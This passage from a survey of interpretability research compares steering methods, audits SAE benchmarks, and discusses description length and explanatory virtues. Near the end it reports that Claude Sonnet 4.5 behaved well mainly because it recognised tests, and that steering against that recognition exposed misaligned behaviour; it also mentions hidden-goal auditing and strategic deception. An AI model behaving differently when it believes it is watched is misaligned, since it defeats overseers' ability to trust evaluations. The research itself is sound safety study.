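The tests covered ten topics, such as coffee, chess and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B. An edit succeeded if the topic's name appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model also rated the text's coherence, because any method produces repetitive text such as "yoga yoga yoga" if the edit is strong enough. Prompting did better than all the editing methods. While coherence stayed within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs and probes needed larger edits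 and did worse, though the probes had classified every test sentence correctly.

The test favours the lenses because success means producing a particular word, and the lenses' features are words. Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens to make models write in French, because it had no suitable token to increase. On the tasks involving French, religious references and gendered language, prompting generally did best, and no other method was consistent.

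The SAE edits were also nearly perpendicular to the lens edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a method has found the direction the model uses for a concept.

### Known and unknown concepts

In all of these tests, the researchers specify the concept first. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are the wrong tool for this, because someone who already knows the concept can collect examples and train a probe, or just mention the concept in a prompt. SAEs should be more useful for finding unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that make people click on it. A probe can't find these, because it needs examples labeled for a concept chosen in advance.

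They cite two kinds of evidence. Some researchers used SAE features to find concepts that predict engagement with headlines or a congressional speaker's party. Others used sparse features to find out what a language model represents when it adds numbers or writes a poem. The experiment by Marks and colleagues on professors and nurses, which needed no examples that separated gender from profession, also supports the argument.

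The distinction explains well why SAEs can do worse than other methods on AxBench and still be useful. It also suggests using an SAE to find candidate concepts, then a probe or prompt to act on them. The candidates may still be unreliable, because SAEs trained from different seeds share only some of their features. Another run might produce other candidates, and a concept that the SAE misses may still be in the model.

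Researchers usually look for sparse autoencoder features whose activity closely follows a behaviour on ordinary prompts, and then steer or ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that such evidence generally does not determine the effect of steering or ablating a feature.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is always 0 on ordinary prompts. One model outputs h₁ and another outputs h₁ + 5h₂. Their outputs are identical on these prompts, so any correlation or probe gives the same result for both. But adding 1 to both coordinates raises the first model's output by 1 and the second's by 6.

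The missing information is how the output F responds to the edit Δ, which one can estimate from the model's gradient at the activation H:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

The gradient estimate takes one backward pass per prompt, as in EAP. Guo and colleagues compared it with the change that a linear probe implies, using SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in 17 to 35%. Part of the reason the probe falls below 50% is probably that it reads only the last token, so it predicts no change when a feature is inactive there.

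Each group in the test had at most eleven prompts, so the activations covered at most ten dimensions and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. More varied prompts might narrow the gap. The result matters a great deal when someone uses a discovered feature to explain or change what a model does, but less for the work on headlines, where the concept only has to predict clicks.

### The reliability of the scores

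Most work on improving SAEs relies on SAEBench, a standard set of measures for comparing SAEs. Chanin (2026) audited six of these measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Sparse probing tests how well a few features predict a label, and a newer version, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Two other measures come from Marks and colleagues. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a biased probe and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the features most associated with it. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether ablating the features for one class damages that class's probe more than the probes for other classes.

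Chanin first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If a measure's five scores have standard deviation s, the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ by about 3.93s before one can trust the difference.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
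| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the necessary difference is almost as large as the score itself. TPP and SCR also have a more basic flaw. When Chanin ablated 500 features, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

Because a stable measure can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin also tested the measures on synthetic activations with 16,384 known directions, using 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one made from 4,096 of the true directions. SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 features ablated, SCR had a rank correlation of −0.64 with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. TPP's correlation was about zero at its usual setting of ten features. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of up to 0.87, but it could not separate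 good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 features, it gave almost every SAE an accuracy above 0.99 on single directions, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Small design changes are the hardest to judge. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores differed enough between variants to distinguish them confidently, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different variant did best with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily report one as an improvement when it had scored best by chance.

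The audit gives little reason to doubt the negative results for SAEs. It concerns differences between similar SAEs, whereas the detection gap in AxBench is between a labelled SAE feature and a probe, and is 0.245. The tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled were also the most reliable part of the suite. But Chanin tested neither AxBench nor MIB, and nobody can check scores on a real language model against its true features.

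In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) object that most interpretability scores in benchmarks weight every feature equally, although a few features account for much of the activation. If 990 features score 0.9 and ten score 0.5, and those ten supply 30% of the total activation, the plain average is 0.896 but the activation-weighted average is 0.78.

Across hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features with the largest share of activation were systematically less interpretable and more redundant. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8% of the activation on each input, and in some SAEs more than 30%. This share tended to be higher in SAEs with a lower L0, including in 17 of 18 groups of SAEs on GPT-2 small. Zhang and Wang therefore question whether a lower L0 separates concepts more finely or mainly concentrates activation in a few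 overused features.

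## Whether a shorter description is a better explanation

A lower L0, a smaller circuit or a shorter code is worth having only if shorter descriptions explain networks better. Most of the methods rely on this assumption. The argument for it draws on both philosophy and information theory, and is only partly sound.

### Why a short description might explain

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, argues that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. The paper compares a logic teacher with students who have just crammed for an exam. The students may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher has never memorised, but the teacher can rebuild it, and many others, from some basic rules and strategies. A student who has only memorised the proof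 cannot continue after forgetting a step.

Short descriptions and predictions both depend on regularities. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of an ideal pendulum. An equation and the starting conditions are enough to reproduce a long record of its positions, and the same equation predicts positions that nobody has recorded. Pure noise has no regularities, so nobody can compress or predict it.

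They then apply this to networks. A network handles new inputs correctly to the extent that its learned internal structure captures regularities in the data, and a good explanation should expose that structure. They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* if both its outputs and its intermediate steps match the network's.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that a network can memorise its answers or rely on many separate rules of thumb, and the argument gives no reason to expect a short explanation in those cases. For example, GPT-2 small seems to use different circuits for subject–verb agreement depending on how the sentence is worded. The rule "match the verb to the subject" is shorter than a list of those circuits and predicts most of the answers, but it doesn't describe how the network reaches them.

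### Short but unreadable

A zip file is shorter than the original and usually harder to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise this objection and answer that only compressions that help someone understand are explanations. That is reasonable, but it means that length alone can't identify an explanation. For example, the input text explains nothing about GPT-2's activations, but a receiver who has the model can compute them from the text, which makes it a far shorter code for them than an SAE's.

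Wilkenfeld also accepts that some compressions don't improve understanding. For example, a computer could shorten its record of a proof by exploiting a pattern in the symbols. Wilkenfeld replies that the account concerns what people can use to rebuild information, and people hardly ever store proofs that way. This may be true of human memory, but an SAE's training isn't limited to compressions people can use unless somebody adds that constraint.

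Ayonrinde and colleagues, who proposed choosing SAEs by description length, build it in as a separate requirement called *independent additivity*. If zᵢ is the part of the code that belongs to feature i, and e gives the explanation of a code, then

e(Σᵢ zᵢ) ≈ Σᵢ e(zᵢ)

A reader should be able to interpret each feature alone and then combine the interpretations. When the interpretations are in words, combining them can mean placing the words side by side, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" give "big blue bouncy ball". "Hot" and "dog" don't combine this way, because a hot dog is not a dog that is hot. This matters because people can't keep track of many such exceptions, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs and far more combinations of three or more.

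The usual SAE decoder satisfies the condition because it adds up the features' directions, but a decoder with nonlinear layers generally does not. Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow features arranged in trees, since a reader can interpret each tree as a unit. In such a tree, for example, "bird" can be active only if "animal" is.

The condition still allows some poor explanations. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that sending the raw activations satisfies it, because a vector is the sum of its coordinates. A dictionary with a separate entry for every activation also satisfies it, because only one entry is used at a time. Neither is a good explanation, since neurons have mixed meanings and the dictionary is a lookup table. A linear decoder guarantees that the contributions add up, but someone still has to check that each one is meaningful.

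By requiring independent additivity, Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore concede much of the objection. Description length helps to choose among descriptions with readable parts, but it doesn't make those parts readable. Additivity doesn't fully capture readability either. Ayonrinde and colleagues infer from it that the total length is the sum of the features' separate lengths. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, however, choosing one colour and then one shape took fewer bits than coding the features separately. The shorter code is at least as easy to read, even though it depends on a relation between the features.

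Relations matter even more for explaining a mechanism, which consists largely of interactions between parts. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that additivity would let someone understand the effect of steering one feature without considering the others. A linear decoder guarantees additivity in the activation, but the later layers are nonlinear, so the effects on the output need not add up. *PIE* needed a separate step to find features that matter mainly in combination. *Compressing Graphs* (2023), which builds on Wilkenfeld's work, proposes that what a person understands has the form of a graph that can be compressed. A graph fits a circuit better than a list of independently readable features does.

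### Which description should be short

Bushnaq and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods search for short descriptions, but of different things. An SAE gives a short description of activations, and VPD, their parameter decomposition method, gives a short description of the weights that matter on an input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the nonlinear steps that turn the input into the output. They regard the description length of the weights in use as a proxy for this, and say they have no reason to think their version of the proxy is the best.

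An invented MLP layer shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose all its neurons read the same number t from the activation, and neuron k outputs ReLU(t − k), which stays at zero until t passes k and then rises with t. The layer writes

f(t) = Σₖ cₖ ReLU(t − k)

along one direction. Both weight matrices have rank one whatever the values of cₖ, so a parameter decomposition can describe them with two parts. If only c₁ is nonzero, f is flat until t passes 1 and then follows a straight line. If thousands of the cₖ have unrelated values, f changes slope thousands of times, and describing it takes a table about as long as the list of neurons. The number of parts and their ranks are the same in both cases.

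The proxy can also make a simple computation look complicated. A matrix that copies a vector of 768 numbers has rank 768, the highest possible for its size, although "copy the input" describes it completely. Bushnaq and colleagues say their frequency loss addresses one way rank can mislead, but that there may be others they haven't identified. Finding a general measure of how simple a part's computation is remains an open problem. Their attribution graphs don't solve this problem, because they show how strongly one part influences another but not how parts interact at a nonlinear step.

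Which description should be short depends on the question. If we are asking how easily a probe can extract a concept, the code for the labels should be short. If we are asking which parts of the network a behaviour depends on, the list of edges should be short. If we are asking how the network works, the description of its computation should be short. The architecture and weights already describe that computation exactly, so a shorter description has to be a higher-level algorithm, and its length should include the map that matches it to the network.

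### What the reader already knows

Wilkenfeld suggests that the choice of language for a description matters little if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. This is supported by a theorem that switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, because adding a translator lets one language run programs written in the other. With enough data, that amount is negligible.

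People who study networks are often not in that position. The GPT-2 SAE's shorter code makes up for the size of its decoder only after tens of thousands of tokens, and someone who examines fifty prompts of 20 tokens each has only 1,000. The theorem also doesn't cover restricted codes such as a list of active SAE features.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and expectations. Explaining the network that does clock arithmetic with a Fourier transform takes only a sentence or two if the reader knows trigonometry, but a reader who doesn't would need a lesson in it first.

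The best explanation also depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Crude steering requires less precision than a guarantee about a safety-critical system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest training a decomposition with an adjustable cut-off, so that the same parts could give a short, rough account of how the network processes an input or a long, accurate one.

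A code can also contain assumptions that its length doesn't reflect. Anyone who uses an SAE assumes that the network represents features as directions and uses few of them at a time. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs add the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. If a feature violates this assumption, the SAE will tend to drop it, and the code will be shorter because it omits something important.

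### Other explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. To show why simplicity is needed, they consider a record of every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is accurate, causal and testable, but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is no simpler than the network and predicts nothing new.

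They regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. A *fruitful* explanation gives a high probability to observations that were not available when somebody devised it. An explanation E is *hard to vary* if no small edit improves

log P(x | E) − k(E)

where x is the data and k is a measure of complexity. This is meant to exclude explanations that people can patch whenever new data contradict them.

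They also value explanations that *unify* observations. For data x₁, …, xₙ, they measure how much better E accounts for the observations together than one by one:

log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

Suppose two lamps are each on half the time. If E attributes both to one switch, the probability that both are on is 1/2, compared with 1/4 if the lamps were independent. The score is one bit, using base-2 logarithms.

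Some of these virtues are forms of compression. The unification score is the number of bits saved by coding the observations together rather than separately. If k is a length in bits, the expression for "hard to vary" is the negative of the total length of a two-part code. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit to it shortens the total code.

Taken literally, that definition does not exclude memorisation. In the earlier string of 1,000 digits that repeats 01 with five exceptions, changing one digit of the block "01" lengthens the message from 72 bits to about 5,000. With a block that spells out the whole string, the message takes 1,020 bits, and changing one digit of the block adds a 10-bit correction. Both explanations count as hard to vary because every such change lengthens the message. They differ in how much length is added, and the rubric that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use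 for their ratings does include whether small changes do serious damage.

Causality is less closely tied to compression, because a correlation can shorten data as much as a mechanism does. An explanation can also succeed with hardly any compression. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter understands why her father is late when she hears that his meeting ran long. Wilkenfeld answers that an adult who knows about meetings understands it better. He may be right, but the child still knows the cause. In *Unification and the Myth of Purely Reductive Understanding* (2019), Shaffer disputes that explanation essentially involves unification.

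### How the methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods on a three-grade scale for how well each takes account of a virtue. One method is clustering, which groups inputs or activations and represents each group by a typical member.

| Method | Causal? | What they credit | What they find lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | No | Testable, and as simple as the number of clusters | Accuracy on complex models; only partly hard to vary |
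| SAEs | Partly | Testable on new data, with one dictionary for all activations at a layer | Only partly hard to vary |
| Circuits | Yes | Testable through interventions | Unification and general laws |
| Compact proofs | Yes | Accuracy and simplicity, and hard to vary | General laws, which they use only partly |

They doubt that SAEs are hard to vary because some features help reconstruction but hardly affect the network's output, so one could change them without consequence. Researchers also often enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without clear justification. They criticise circuit research for usually explaining one behaviour at a time. If two related tasks share components, the usual methods don't favour explaining both with the same parts.

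The ratings are judgements, and both authors have worked on methods they rate, Ayonrinde on description length for SAEs and Jaburi on compact proofs. They credit description length with solving three problems for SAEs: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and uniqueness. The evidence for the first two comes mainly from toy models and handwritten digits. Minimising description length does not guarantee uniqueness, since different sets of axes can have exactly the same length and error. Compact proofs also have an advantage in the table because they evaluate explanations that other methods supply. Each proof requires a causal account of the network, which usually comes from circuit analysis.

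Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not rate probing, but their criteria suggest how it would rate. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations* sets three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and an intervention must be able to make the network mistake an input for one that has the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a successful probe establishes the first condition. It doesn't establish the other two, so a probe without an intervention would rate poorly on causality, about the same as clustering. With an intervention, it could form part of a causal explanation, as an SAE could.

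A probe does better on testability, because it can fail on held-out labels. It would rate poorly on unification, because it concerns only one label. An MDL probe should rate higher on simplicity than an ordinary one, because the rubric gives full credit for measuring length in bits and partial credit for counting entities. Large probes are also easy to vary. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so it could have fit nearly any labels.

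### Judging methods by their use

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes judging methods by what people can do with them. The team says it has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It recommends choosing a *proxy task*, meaning one with a measurable result that tracks progress towards the real goal, which for this team is the safety of advanced AI.

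The argument draws heavily on the team's experience with SAEs in 2024. The team had measured progress by plotting sparsity against reconstruction error, and now thinks it would have learned more from proxy tasks. Nobody knew how low the error needed to be, or what a lower error meant for an SAE's uses. By contrast, the team could test its prediction that a classifier built on a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and that prediction mostly failed. SAEs did help people discover things they had not been looking for, such as representations of whether a model knows facts about something.

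The leading example of practical success in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) does not involve a short description of a computation. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda concludes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

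However, a method can be useful without explaining the model. Prompting was the best way to steer models in AxBench, and it describes nothing inside them. The DeepMind team agrees that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, but argues that proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one such task, some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and others try to discover it. A new prediction derived from an explanation also counts as a test of understanding. One example would be the prediction that long lists would cause nesting mistakes in weight-sparse models, which came from an explanation based on detailed reverse engineering.

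A proxy task can mislead as badly as L0 can. The team warns that a lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that comparisons with simpler methods select whatever beats the baseline, even if it produced no understanding.

People who want full reverse engineering mostly justify it by its eventual uses. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Nanda's position with that of Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers. Gao supports a long-term effort to find circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he thinks deeper understanding will carry over when models change. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that methods based on activations make it hard to edit weights predictably or to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar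 data. As a first demonstration, they changed the output direction of one VPD part by hand, which altered their model's predictions of emoticons. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes the further aim of using labelled parts to predict what a model will learn from a training example and then change what it learns.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how long to wait for results. A commenter on the DeepMind post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that open-ended research may produce the largest discoveries and wants some people to pursue it, but thinks researchers already favour it too much.

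*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* cites the discovery of induction heads as an example of analysis that proved useful later. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Their discovery led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. The example is a reason to be patient with such analysis, but it does not show that a complete account is needed, because the discovery concerned one mechanism in networks that remained mostly unexplained.
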